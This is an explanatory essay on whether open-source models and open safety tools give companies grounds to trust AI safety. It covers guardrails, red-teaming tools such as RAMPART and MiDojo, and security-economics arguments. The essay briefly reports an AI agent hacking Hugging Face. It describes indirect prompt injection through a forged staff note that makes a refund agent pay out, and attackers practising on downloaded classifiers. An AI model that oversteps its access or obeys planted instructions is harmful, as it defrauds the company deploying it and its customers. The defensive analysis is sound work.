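# Open-source development and transparency as grounds for trusting AI safety in companies

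## What can be open in an AI system, and how openness could support trust

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means releasing parts of an AI system so that people outside the organisation that built it can use, inspect, change and share them. The idea comes from open-source software, whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 96% of code bases use such software. In AI, the developer trains a model or builds a tool, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use. A deployer can rent a closed model, which stays on the developer's servers, or download an open one and run it on machines of its own choosing. Advocates of openness argue that a company that downloads a model has better grounds for trust because it can check the model's safety itself, while a closed vendor's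 customer has to accept the vendor's assurances.

How much the company can check depends on what the developer released. A model consists mostly of weights (or parameters), the numbers that a training program adjusts over a huge set of examples until the outputs are right. An engineer can work out what source code does by reading it line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. This is one reason to take seriously the warning in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) that the practices and benefits of open-source software do not fully carry over to AI.

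### The parts of a deployed system

A broadband company that wants an automated agent to handle customer complaints might download a language model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, in this case old support chats. The company would connect the model to its billing system so that the agent could look up accounts and issue small refunds. It would also add guardrails, which are separate checks on the model's inputs, outputs or actions that can block a rude reply or an oversized refund. The finished agent would have at least six parts that someone could publish.

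| Part | What it is | What a company can check if the part is public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Whether the data contain private or copyrighted material, a slant, or the very questions that the developer later used as a test |
| Training code | The programs and settings that filtered the data and ran the training | How the developer chose the data and what behaviour the training rewarded |
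| Weights | The trained numbers themselves | How the model behaves on the company's own cases, what happens inside it, and how fine-tuning changes it |
| Evaluation results | The developer's test scores | What the developer tested and what it skipped; with the test code and questions, whether the scores come out the same again |
| Guardrails | The checks around the model | What they block and what they miss, apart from the model |
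| Surrounding software | The code that links the model to accounts, tools and logs | What the agent has permission to do, and whether the code enforces the limits |

The weights are the most immediately useful of these to the broadband company. It can run ten thousand old complaints through the model before any customer uses it. But it cannot find out where a behaviour came from with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of researchers working with Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, who inserted new information into the training data and then watched the model memorise and forget it. They needed the full data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

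The guardrails and most of the surrounding software in this example belong to the broadband company. Even if a developer published everything it has, those parts would still be private.

### Open weights, open-source AI and open development

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and training code. Most of the powerful models loosely called "open source" are open-weight models. Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which is enough detail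 about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where to get whatever is public or for sale. Few released models meet the definition.

The definition requires developers to share data information, but not always the data itself, and this is disputed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the definition "terrible". He argued that training data is a neural network's source code, since it is how the model gets programmed, and that a definition that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It argues that people write the Linux kernel, whereas a model acquires its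 abilities in training, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. The Initiative also points to medicine, where the law may allow a developer to train on patient records but forbid sharing them. Developers must still share whatever data they lawfully can.

Schneier seems to have the stronger argument about trust, though the Initiative may well be right about what people need to modify a model. If the broadband company wants to know whether the developer trained on leaked customer records, the developer's own description of the data does not settle the question. The Initiative acknowledges that training data are important for studying a model, and it does not offer the definition as a safety standard or certify individual systems.

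The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects, backs a graded scheme instead. In the Model Openness Framework, White and colleagues pull apart two things that the word "open" tends to blur. Completeness is how many of a model's parts the developer releases. Openness, in their narrower sense, is whether the licence on each part lets people use, change and share it without restriction. They list 17 components and sort releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

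- Class III (Open Model) covers the model's architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and its data. A company can run and alter the model, but White and colleagues say that it cannot confirm all of the developer's claims.
- Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data, so that an outsider can rerun the developer's tests and debug.
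- Class I (Open Science) adds the training datasets, the code that cleaned them, a full research paper and intermediate checkpoints. At this level an outsider can audit the model from beginning to end.

The framework is strict about licences, sometimes at the expense of what matters to an inspector. BLOOM, a multilingual model built in public by a large research collaboration, does not count as open because its licence restricts some uses. Yet it sits near the top of the European Open Source AI Index, which rates a model's components separately, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026). A company checking for safety would learn more from BLOOM than from many models that have less restrictive licences but release only their weights. The classes also rely on developers' own reports, which outsiders can dispute. White and colleagues explicitly leave out safety, red teaming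 (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail), security and the components that serve a model to users. The broadband company could therefore choose a Class I model without learning anything more about whether its own customer-facing agent is safe.

Governments have also started to define these terms. In May 2026, the G7's non-binding *Vision on AI Openness* proposed four labels (G7, 2026). "Weights Available AI" includes the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" includes the same components under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, but if sharing the data is legally or technically impossible, the developer must describe them instead. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the developer to share the training data in every case. The ministers admit that people still dispute these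 terms, and they ask anyone who describes an AI as open to state which components are available. For buyers, that is probably the most useful practice, whichever definitions are adopted.

All these labels describe what a developer releases. Open development means building a system in public, with visible code, reviews, known faults and decisions, and with outside contributions. OpenUK, a British body for open technology, observes that communities built much of the world's open-source software this way, while companies generally finish a model in private and then share it. The tools around models, such as software for building agents, are more often developed in public. A cautious deployer can check how the maintainers of such a tool handled recent bug reports, how long a serious one went unanswered and who decided what to do, but has no such record to check for a model that was released only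 once it was finished.

### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means disclosing information about a system and its maker, which a company can do without releasing the model. A closed vendor might publish a long account of its training data and failed tests, while an open-weight developer might upload the weights with two pages of description. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that weights alone do not ensure transparency, reproducibility or accountability while other critical components stay closed. The Open Source Initiative's guide to open weights similarly says that they may be enough for some low-stakes uses, but not for fields such as healthcare or loan underwriting.

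Accountability is a separate idea. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a standard work in public administration, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applied to AI, this means that an identifiable party can be made to explain a failure, correct it and bear the consequences. If the agent overcharges a pensioner, the actor is presumably the broadband company and the forum might be a regulator or a court, but a file of weights cannot fill either role. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, object to the assumption that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

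### What an inspector can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms for the kinds of access an inspector can have to an AI system. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs, which is enough to run standard test sets and try attacks by trial and error. With white-box access, the inspector can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and can fine-tune the model. The inspector can then calculate damaging inputs from the model's internals and search for abilities that appear only after further training. With grey-box access, the inspector sees some of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

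An inspector can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, or the reverse. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access to the model but often very little outside-the-box access. A closed vendor can give a chosen auditor outside-the-box access alone, or both kinds, without publishing anything. This kind of controlled access for vetted people is called structured access. One version lets auditors run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them.

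An agent built entirely from open parts can still be a closed system to the people it affects. The broadband company's staff have white-box access to the model, but its customers can only type messages to the agent. If the agent refuses a refund, a customer can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, because black-box access hides the separate parts of a system.

### From publication to accountability

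Supporters of openness usually state their case as a single step. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on one of its unreleased models had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the platform's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders were at a disadvantage because they could not get at the model. OpenUK reports his view that open models were becoming more secure than closed ones through access and transparency. Spelled out, the argument from access to trust has six steps:

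1. The developer publishes the relevant part.
2. Someone competent inspects it.
3. The inspector finds the flaw.
4. The inspector reports it, and someone fixes it.
5. The deployer installs the fix.
6. Someone answers for the harm.

Any of these six steps can fail, and the failures compound. In a hypothetical case where each step has a 90% chance of success, given success at the one before, the whole sequence would succeed about 53% of the time. At 70% per step, it would succeed about 12% of the time. A strong first step therefore does not guarantee much. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, call such breakdowns "failures of openness". They borrow from system safety, the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including people and institutions. Their simplest example is a model whose licence lets anyone modify it, but which few people can fine-tune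 because doing so takes so much computing power.

Suppose the broadband company's model treats customer text laid out like an internal staff note as an order and issues a refund. Because the weights are public, outsiders can in principle discover this fault. But if it comes from a batch of unpublished training examples, they may not learn its cause.

Someone also has to inspect what has been released. Thousands of people may download it without checking it, and the broadband company may have no staff who could do so, or may assume that others already have. Kemper and Kolkman (2018) conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Even a capable inspector might miss this fault, since it appears only when someone thinks to try a fake staff note. Someone who does find it may use it to collect refunds instead of reporting it.

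Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed needs somewhere to report it and someone willing to act on the report. Paris and Rismani count working feedback channels among the conditions that openness depends on. Open weights have an advantage if the developer ignores the report, because others can fine-tune a corrected version and, where the licence permits, publish it, which nobody outside the company can do for a closed model.

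Closed vendors are better placed to get a fix installed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, points out that the host of a closed model can roll out a correction to every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model depends on each deployer to adopt the correction, and cannot see who is still running the old version. The broadband company also has to do more than download the new model. Because it fine-tuned the old one, it must fine-tune the new one and test it again. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the company could undo the fix in the process.

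That leaves the refunds already paid and any customers whose accounts the agent muddled. GSDRC's *Enforcement and sanctions*, a guide to accountability in government, treats sanctions as the last step in accountability and holds that open data cannot make up for a lack of institutions to impose them. The same seems true of open weights. Open-source licences typically shield the developer from liability, so the broadband company will probably be solely responsible for the agent unless a law or separate contract provides otherwise.

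## Open safety tools in companies: the projects and how they are used

If the broadband company is accountable for its agent, it needs evidence about the whole agent, which no model developer can supply. Since late 2025, several large technology firms have published tools that companies can use to build guardrails and test agents themselves. The tools are new, and most information about them comes from the firms that made them.

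### How a guardrail handles one request

Suppose the company lets its agent refund up to £20 without asking anyone. A customer writes that a manager has already approved a refund of £400 and that the agent should send it now. With guardrails in place, the request goes through four stages:

1. A separate program checks the message before it reaches the model. The program may look for fixed patterns, or it may be a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "ordinary complaint" and "attempted fraud". If it flags the message, the software can refuse the request or pass it to a member of staff.
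2. The main model receives the message, the company's instructions and the customer's account record. It produces a draft reply and perhaps a command to the billing system to pay out £400.
3. Another check runs on the draft and the command before either takes effect. A line of ordinary code can block any refund above £20. Catching a rude reply, or one that gives away the company's internal refund rules, usually takes a classifier.
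4. The software logs the message, the results of both checks, the version of the rules in force and what the agent finally did.

The account record in stage 2 is also an input. Red Hat (2026), a company that sells open-source software to businesses, describes attacks in which the harmful instruction is in a calendar invitation, a log line or a database record that the agent reads during legitimate work. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. If the broadband company checks only what customers type, a forged staff note in an account record reaches the model unchecked.

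The company also has to decide how readily the first check should flag a message. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attempted frauds, and the check catches 90% of frauds but also flags 1% of honest messages. It would stop nine frauds and delay about 100 honest customers. A stricter setting might catch the tenth fraud but delay several hundred more customers.

Companies that wanted a classifier for their own rules used to have to collect examples of violations, train a classifier on them, and repeat the process whenever the rules changed, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's new safety tools* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight classifiers that take a written policy as input each time they check a text, so a company can change its rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the classifier. The company sets the categories,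 definitions and thresholds, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains.

The classifiers write out their reasoning along with each verdict, which takes time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to choose which texts the slower ones should check. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on large sets of examples still do better on complex tasks. When OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once, it counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. According to CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard*, the larger model managed this 46.3% of the time, slightly more often than one of OpenAI's much bigger general models, but this score doesn't measure how many frauds would get through at the broadband company.

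Downloadable weights probably help an auditor most by making it possible to replay old decisions. If a customer complains that the agent wrongly treated her as a fraudster, the auditor can rerun the check with the logged message, that day's policy and the same version of the classifier. The auditor can then reword the message or the policy to find out what caused the verdict. With a closed moderation service, the vendor might have replaced the classifier since then, and the auditor could not restore the old one. The classifier's written reasoning is less helpful than it looks, because it can be plausible without matching how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's technical report has a section on hallucinated reasoning.

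Attackers can download the same weights and practise on them. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, told Nolan that this would make it easier to find ways past the classifiers. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought the release was still useful because determined attackers already get past the major developers' safeguards, and the classifiers would stop less determined ones.

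### From a written policy to a tested agent

A classifier that follows the company's policy is only as good as the policy, and someone still has to decide which attacks to test it against. In many companies, people do this by hand. They read the policy documents, list the risks, decide which ones apply to a particular agent, write tests, interpret the results, add guardrails and test again. Red Hat argues that this slows approvals and leaves scattered records, making it hard for a company to show an auditor what it did.

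In August 2026 Red Hat, a subsidiary of IBM, launched asago (AI Safety and Governance Orchestration), an open-source project that aims to automate the sequence and connect existing tools. SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat leads open-source project to automate AI governance* (2026) describes the goal as an audit trail from each safeguard back to the policy requirement behind it. Ten partners joined at the start, including IBM Research, Microsoft, Nvidia, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute.

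If the whole design worked, the company would test its refund agent roughly as follows. The company uploads a policy that limits refunds to £20 and forbids the agent to reveal one customer's details to another. A program called the policy mapper picks out the risks in the policy and matches each to an entry in the IBM Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks with links to outside frameworks such as the EU AI Act. Some of these risks, such as leaking personal details, are technical enough for software to test. For each of these, a scenario generator writes a specific attack based on what the agent can do, perhaps a forged staff note in an account record with an order to refund £400.

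Red-teaming tools then run the attacks against the agent. If the agent pays out, a recommender proposes a fix, such as a guardrail that blocks refunds above the limit whatever the model outputs. The company applies the fix and runs the same attacks again. Once the agent passes, asago writes the configuration files that deploy the guardrail, and the record links the guardrail to the failed test, the risk and the sentence in the policy.

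Only parts of asago existed at launch. People could try the policy mapper, with some worked examples, and MiDojo, Red Hat's open-source tool for testing agents against indirect prompt injection. Red Hat wrote that it "envisions" the recommender starting with guardrails and later extending to other kinds of fix. In its launch statement, Red Hat described asago as being in its "project formation phase" and said the project "will" build the audit trail. The promise of safe systems in "days, not months or years" is also an aim.

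MiDojo, the most concrete of these projects, puts fake tools between the agent and its real ones. When the refund agent looks up an account, the fake tool can fetch the real record, insert the forged note and record what the agent does next. This lets the company test the agent it is about to deploy. With AgentDojo, an earlier framework from which Red Hat took several ideas, the company would have had to rebuild the agent's surroundings inside the test program. MiDojo gives one score for security, meaning that the agent resisted the attack, and another for utility, meaning that it still finished its task. With a security score alone, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect result. If the agent never read the forged note, MiDojo marks the test as not applicable rather than as a pass. This is a good rule, because counting attacks that never reached the agent as passes can make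 almost any agent look safe.

Red Hat staff have also taken one customer-service agent through the earlier stages. In *Policy driven agentic red teaming*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, Azmat, Pandraju and four Red Hat colleagues report that their software extracted 27 risks from a single policy document and generated 31 attack scenarios in eight classes of threat. The software links each requirement to the passage it came from and flags any scenario that a given red-teaming tool cannot properly run or observe. The abstract gives the number of tests but not how many the agent failed or whether any fix helped.

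The policy mapper deserves the most scrutiny because every later stage depends on it. *asago*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, warns that a wrong mapping would produce safeguards that look compliant but are not. Tying each risk to a passage helps a reviewer catch risks that the mapper invented or misread. It helps much less with clauses the mapper missed, because a missed clause leads to no test and so to no failure. Rubinlake advises running the mapper on one real policy and one deployed agent, then comparing its output with what the compliance staff produced by hand. This would take little effort and would also catch omissions.

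### Incidents as repeatable tests

Testing before launch does not catch a flaw that a customer discovers later, or one that returns after an update. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* presents RAMPART, an open-source framework that addresses this by turning incidents and red-team findings into tests that run automatically whenever engineers change an AI agent.

For the refund flaw, an engineer would write a test that plants the forged note in an account record, sends the agent an ordinary question about a bill, and checks whether the agent called the refund tool. This detects a refund even if the agent's reply is polite. If the test fails, the company can have its systems reject the change that caused the failure.

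A language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so one pass means little. RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a threshold, and Microsoft gives the example of requiring an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would still pass that threshold about 38% of the time with ten runs, but only about 2% of the time with a hundred. Even an agent that is safe 80% of the time may be unsuitable for handling refunds. If each attempt to get an improper refund has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one payout. Customers therefore need to know both the threshold and the number of runs to judge what a company means by "passed RAMPART".

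RAMPART supplies the attack procedure, the grading logic and the report files. According to Microsoft's documentation, a company using it has to write the code that connects its agent to RAMPART and choose what to test. The documentation lists only one kind of attack so far, indirect prompt injection. Microsoft released the package as version 0.1.0, a number programmers usually give to early software.

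RAMPART builds on PyRIT, an older Microsoft tool for red teaming. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, inspected PyRIT's code to see whether it could handle attacks on agents. The alliance found that PyRIT tests a model's outputs but has no built-in way to run a real agent or call its tools. If PyRIT were closed, customers might have learned this only from the vendor, if at all.

Microsoft released a second tool, Clarity, alongside RAMPART. It prompts engineers with questions about a design before they build it, and saves their decisions, the options they rejected and their reasons as plain text files next to the code. These files could help with accountability, because a company that has to explain why its agent could issue refunds would have a record from when it made that decision. The files belong to the company that uses Clarity, although the tool itself is open.

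### What an auditor gains

Red Hat's interest in safety testing predates asago. In December 2025 it bought Chatterbox Labs, a firm founded in 2011 whose AIMI products give risk scores for language models and older kinds of predictive AI. In Red Hat's announcement, Chatterbox co-founder Stuart Battersby said that safety must not become "a proprietary black box" and that the purchase would bring the firm's metrics to the open-source community. The announcement includes no date or licence for releasing the AIMI code. Battersby now works on asago, and Red Hat's introduction to that project mentions AIMI only in his biography. Until Red Hat publishes the method, an auditor who receives an AIMI score has to trust it, much as with any closed product.

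| Tool | What an auditor can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The classifier's weights, and its verdicts on any policy and message the auditor supplies | OpenAI's training examples and internal test questions |
| asago, with MiDojo | The code that links policy clauses to risks, the planted attacks and the scoring rules | The company's policies, test results and live logs |
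| RAMPART | The attack procedure, the grading logic and the handling of repeated runs | The company's own tests and thresholds, and Microsoft's incident files |
| AIMI | Only what Red Hat chooses to publish | The scoring method, unless Red Hat releases it |

Anyone can check how the open tools measure safety, though companies usually keep the results private. Access to the code is still useful. An auditor who knows that MiDojo excludes attacks that never reached the agent can interpret a score of 95% correctly and ask for the excluded cases. But an outsider who has all the code and none of the company's results can't tell how its agent performed. An auditor with structured access to a closed vendor's test method and records would be better informed than a member of the public reading the asago repository.

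### Who controls the projects

Open code under one company's control is independent only in a limited sense. Anyone can check it, and anyone who dislikes its direction can copy it and develop the copy separately, which is called forking. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers both asago and gpt-oss-safeguard, permits this. But the company still chooses which attacks the tool tries by default, which outside contributions to accept and when to stop maintaining it. Forks also need maintainers, and a broadband company is unlikely to take on that work.

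Red Hat seems to be firmly in charge of asago for now. Its staff wrote the technical introduction and the DEF CON poster, and its parent company supplies the risk catalogue. Red Hat invites outsiders to take part in governance through the code-sharing site GitHub, but its launch statement contains no rules on who approves changes or what happens if the partners disagree. Rubinlake thinks the long list of partners lowers the risk that a single vendor will take control, but it wants to see more than one or two of them contribute before it rates the project more highly. Contributions are the more useful guide, since lending a name to a launch takes very little effort.

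Most of those making claims for these tools have a commercial interest in them. Red Hat plans to offer MiDojo as a preview in Red Hat AI, its commercial platform, and asago is to write its configuration files for systems that include Ansible, a Red Hat product. Alquimia AI, another partner, sells a platform for agents. Microsoft sells agents and the cloud services they run on. OpenAI gave its classifiers away while its rival Anthropic was winning business customers, partly through a reputation for stronger safeguards. Nolan cites a survey in which Anthropic had 32% of the business market and OpenAI had 25%. These motives are a reason to give less weight to the praise in the announcements, though they don't make the tools bad and may well keep them funded.

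Control can also extend to what counts as safe. Nolan reports a warning from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, that OpenAI's standards would entrench one organisation's view of safety if the whole industry adopted them. gpt-oss-safeguard partly addresses this concern because each company writes its own policy. But writing a good policy is hard, and many companies will use a ready-made one. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied a set of policies for protecting teenagers. Developers can read and edit every line of them, which is more than most closed moderation services allow, though busy developers will probably keep the defaults.

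The same issue arises with the site from which companies download the tools. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss-safeguard through Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models. An analyst quoted in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) says that for most businesses, the practical way to get an open-weight model is through that site. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue and concludes that Nvidia is paying for a strategic position. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier because its founders wanted to stay independent.

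Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. It promises that the site will remain open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Forkast objects that a company that supplies the chips and owns the main distribution channel has a standing incentive to act as gatekeeper, whatever it has promised. Similarly, US Justice Department officials looking into the deal have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

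An owner of Hugging Face could change which models appear first, what hosting costs and which test results the site displays, but it could not withdraw the licence on a model that people have already downloaded. NVIDIA is the largest contributor of open models there, with more than 500, and it lists model evaluation as one area it can help Hugging Face improve. It would then help assess models that compete with its own. A deployer can partly protect itself by keeping verified copies of the models and tools it depends on, which also guards against tampering, and by running its own tests instead of relying on the site's rankings.

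### Results from companies that use the tools

Launch announcements show what companies intend to build, but they are not evidence that any agent became safer. Results from actual use are scarce, and Rubinlake found no independent deployment, benchmark or user account of asago.

Microsoft comes closest to a measured result. Its incident team took one reported vulnerability, used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of it, applied fixes and tested the variants again. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the company's AI red team, as saying that this took hours instead of the weeks experts would have needed. CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft's new red team combo AI agents* puts the saving at a week's work. Both figures come from Microsoft, which made the tool, and measure labour. Neither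 report gives the number of variants that still worked after the fixes, which a customer would want to know. Faster testing may well lead to better fixes, since engineers can try more variants, but nobody has published a comparison that tests this.

Hugging Face benefited from openness in a different way when it responded to the July 2026 break-in. Gizmodo reports that the company turned to a Chinese open model for help because closed models' restrictions on cybersecurity work got in the way. That is an advantage for a deployer in an emergency, but it came from having a model that no vendor could restrict. It would have been the same if nobody had ever inspected the model for flaws.

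The consulting firm Milliman has published a less encouraging test of an agent it built. The security company DeepKeep attacked the agent and got past a guardrail almost throughout the exercise. The test covers only one agent and does not compare open guardrails with closed ones. But Milliman had outsiders attack its own system and published the failure, and the launches of asago, RAMPART and gpt-oss-safeguard lacked this sort of evidence.

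## Arguments and formal results on openness and security

With so few results from companies, the case for openness relies heavily on older arguments from computer security. There are two kinds of attacker to consider, and an argument that holds for the first may fail for the second. The first attacks a system that someone else runs, like the customer who plants a forged staff note for the broadband company's agent to read. The second downloads a model and uses it to harm third parties, perhaps by writing scam emails.

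### The case for open design

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't redesign its whole system every time the enemy captures a manual. Designers who follow this principle must assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it.

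Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made open design one of their eight principles for secure systems. They argued that if security depends only on keys and passwords, many reviewers can examine the rest of the system without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is adequate for his purposes. Advocates of open AI now make essentially the same point about sceptical users to companies. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. In a footnote, they admitted that people used to military security often disagreed, because a secret design might make a break-in harder, especially by raising the intruder's risk of detection.

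Both principles assume that designers can concentrate a system's security in something small and secret. The broadband company's £20 refund limit meets this condition because it is ordinary code on the company's own server, so a fraudster who has read every line still can't change it. The classifier that flags attempted fraud has no key. A fraudster can practise on a downloaded copy without being detected, and the company has no password to change in response. Misusing a downloaded model is even easier, because the user has the whole mechanism, including the safeguards, and can alter it.

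The other classic argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who claimed in 1998 that to many eyes, all bugs are shallow, meaning that if enough people look at the code, each bug will be easy for somebody. This requires people who actually look, recognize flaws and report them. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, objects that a component is only as secure as the scrutiny it really gets. Volunteers mostly fix failures that irritate them, so they are unlikely to study the Linux drivers for smartcards as hard as an enemy government might. But Anderson also partly supports Raymond, because after one person has tested a program until it seems reliable, a second tester often finds new bugs quickly. Adding a new tester therefore helps more than having the same person test for longer. Open-source software has a long record that provides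 evidence of how many people look in practice.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Attackers can also search open-source code for vulnerabilities. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The proof starts with a large program that has many bugs. Each bug has its own failure rate, ε, which is roughly the chance that an hour of random testing triggers it. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt), so testers find the common bugs early and the rare ones slowly. Anderson shows that in a well-tested program, the number of bugs with a rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε. There are about as many bugs that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as bugs that appear once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. To get the failure rate of the whole program after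 t hours, multiply each bug's rate by the number of such bugs and by their chance of survival, then add up over all rates:

∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

The failure rate is K divided by the hours of testing, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate. If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once every 10,000 hours.

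Suppose bugs are five times harder to find without the source code. Anderson cites an estimate of three to five times for mature systems.

- If the code is open, defenders test for 10,000 hours. An attacker who then starts looking needs about 10,000 hours to find a remaining bug.
- If the code is closed to everyone, the defenders' 10,000 hours achieve only what 2,000 hours would have achieved with the source. An attacker with the source would need just 2,000 hours to find a bug. But the attacker doesn't have it either, so the search takes five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again.

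Anderson compares this result to a theorem in economics that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue in ideal conditions. Real auctions of mobile phone spectrum raised very large sums for some governments and very little for others, because conditions were not ideal. Such a theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter. Some readers instead took the result to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones.

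Extending the formula slightly makes these easier to see. Let openness speed up attackers' searches by a factor a and defenders' searches by a factor d, and let it multiply the hours defenders put in by n. Attackers then find flaws at a rate of a/(n × d) × K/t. In Anderson's ideal case, a equals d and n is 1.

| Who gets access | a | d | n | Rate at which attackers find flaws, compared with a fully closed system |
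|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no extra defenders | 5 | 5 | 1 | The same |
| Everyone, with four times the defenders' hours | 5 | 5 | 4 | A quarter |
| Everyone, but access helps attackers more | 5 | 2 | 1 | Two and a half times |
| Vetted auditors only | 1 | 5 | 1 | A fifth |

The last row gives the formal case for structured access. On these numbers, publication beats structured access only if openness brings in more than five times as many hours of competent testing. But the row assumes that the auditors replace all the testing that defenders would have done under a closed system. A vendor that lets three auditors in for a week gets far less benefit. Anderson also doubted that commercial software firms gained much from their own testers' access to the source, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source soon do more testing than a few dozen insiders with it.

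### What tips the balance

The equivalence holds only if there are many independent bugs, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. The last condition is the least realistic. Anderson reports that IBM used to wait until customers had reported a bug in its mainframe operating systems eight times before fixing it. Customers also delay updates, often sensibly, because an update can break a system they depend on.

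To see how much delay matters, suppose an attacker and a defender are both looking for the same flaw. Each would need 100 days on average to find it without access and 20 days with access. If A and D are the attacker's and the defender's daily chances of finding the flaw, the probability that the attacker finds it before the fix takes effect is 1 − D/(A + D) × e^(−A × delay).

| Situation | Fix takes effect after 1 day | Fix takes effect after 30 days |
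|---|---|---|
| Closed, equal numbers | 50% | 63% |
| Open, equal numbers | 52% | 89% |
| Open, four times as many defenders | 24% | 82% |

Extra defenders help a great deal when fixes are quick, but hardly at all when they are slow. This puts open-weight models at a disadvantage, because their developers can't install a fix on anyone else's machine. In this example, a closed host that repairs its model overnight (50%) does better than an open project with four times the defenders whose fixes take a month to reach users (82%).

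But closed vendors are sometimes slow. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame. With a delay that long, the attacker in the closed example would find the flaw before the vendor fixed it about 97% of the time. In Anderson's experience, many vendors kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. Openness helps because a vendor can't keep a flaw quiet if others can find and publish it.

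A safety fix never takes effect for someone who downloads a model to misuse it. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that even harmless users may refuse safety updates, because these often remove something the model could do, whereas ordinary software updates usually protect the person who installs them. They give the example of an artist who wants an image generator to keep producing nudes.

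The number of defenders is also less certain than Raymond's slogan implies. Each company that relies on a shared tool would like somebody else to test it. In an analysis that Anderson cites, the economist Hal Varian concludes that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, people put in less than would be best for the group, but security still improves as more of them join. An open project with many free-riders may therefore be better tested than a closed one, though less well than people might expect from its number of downloads.

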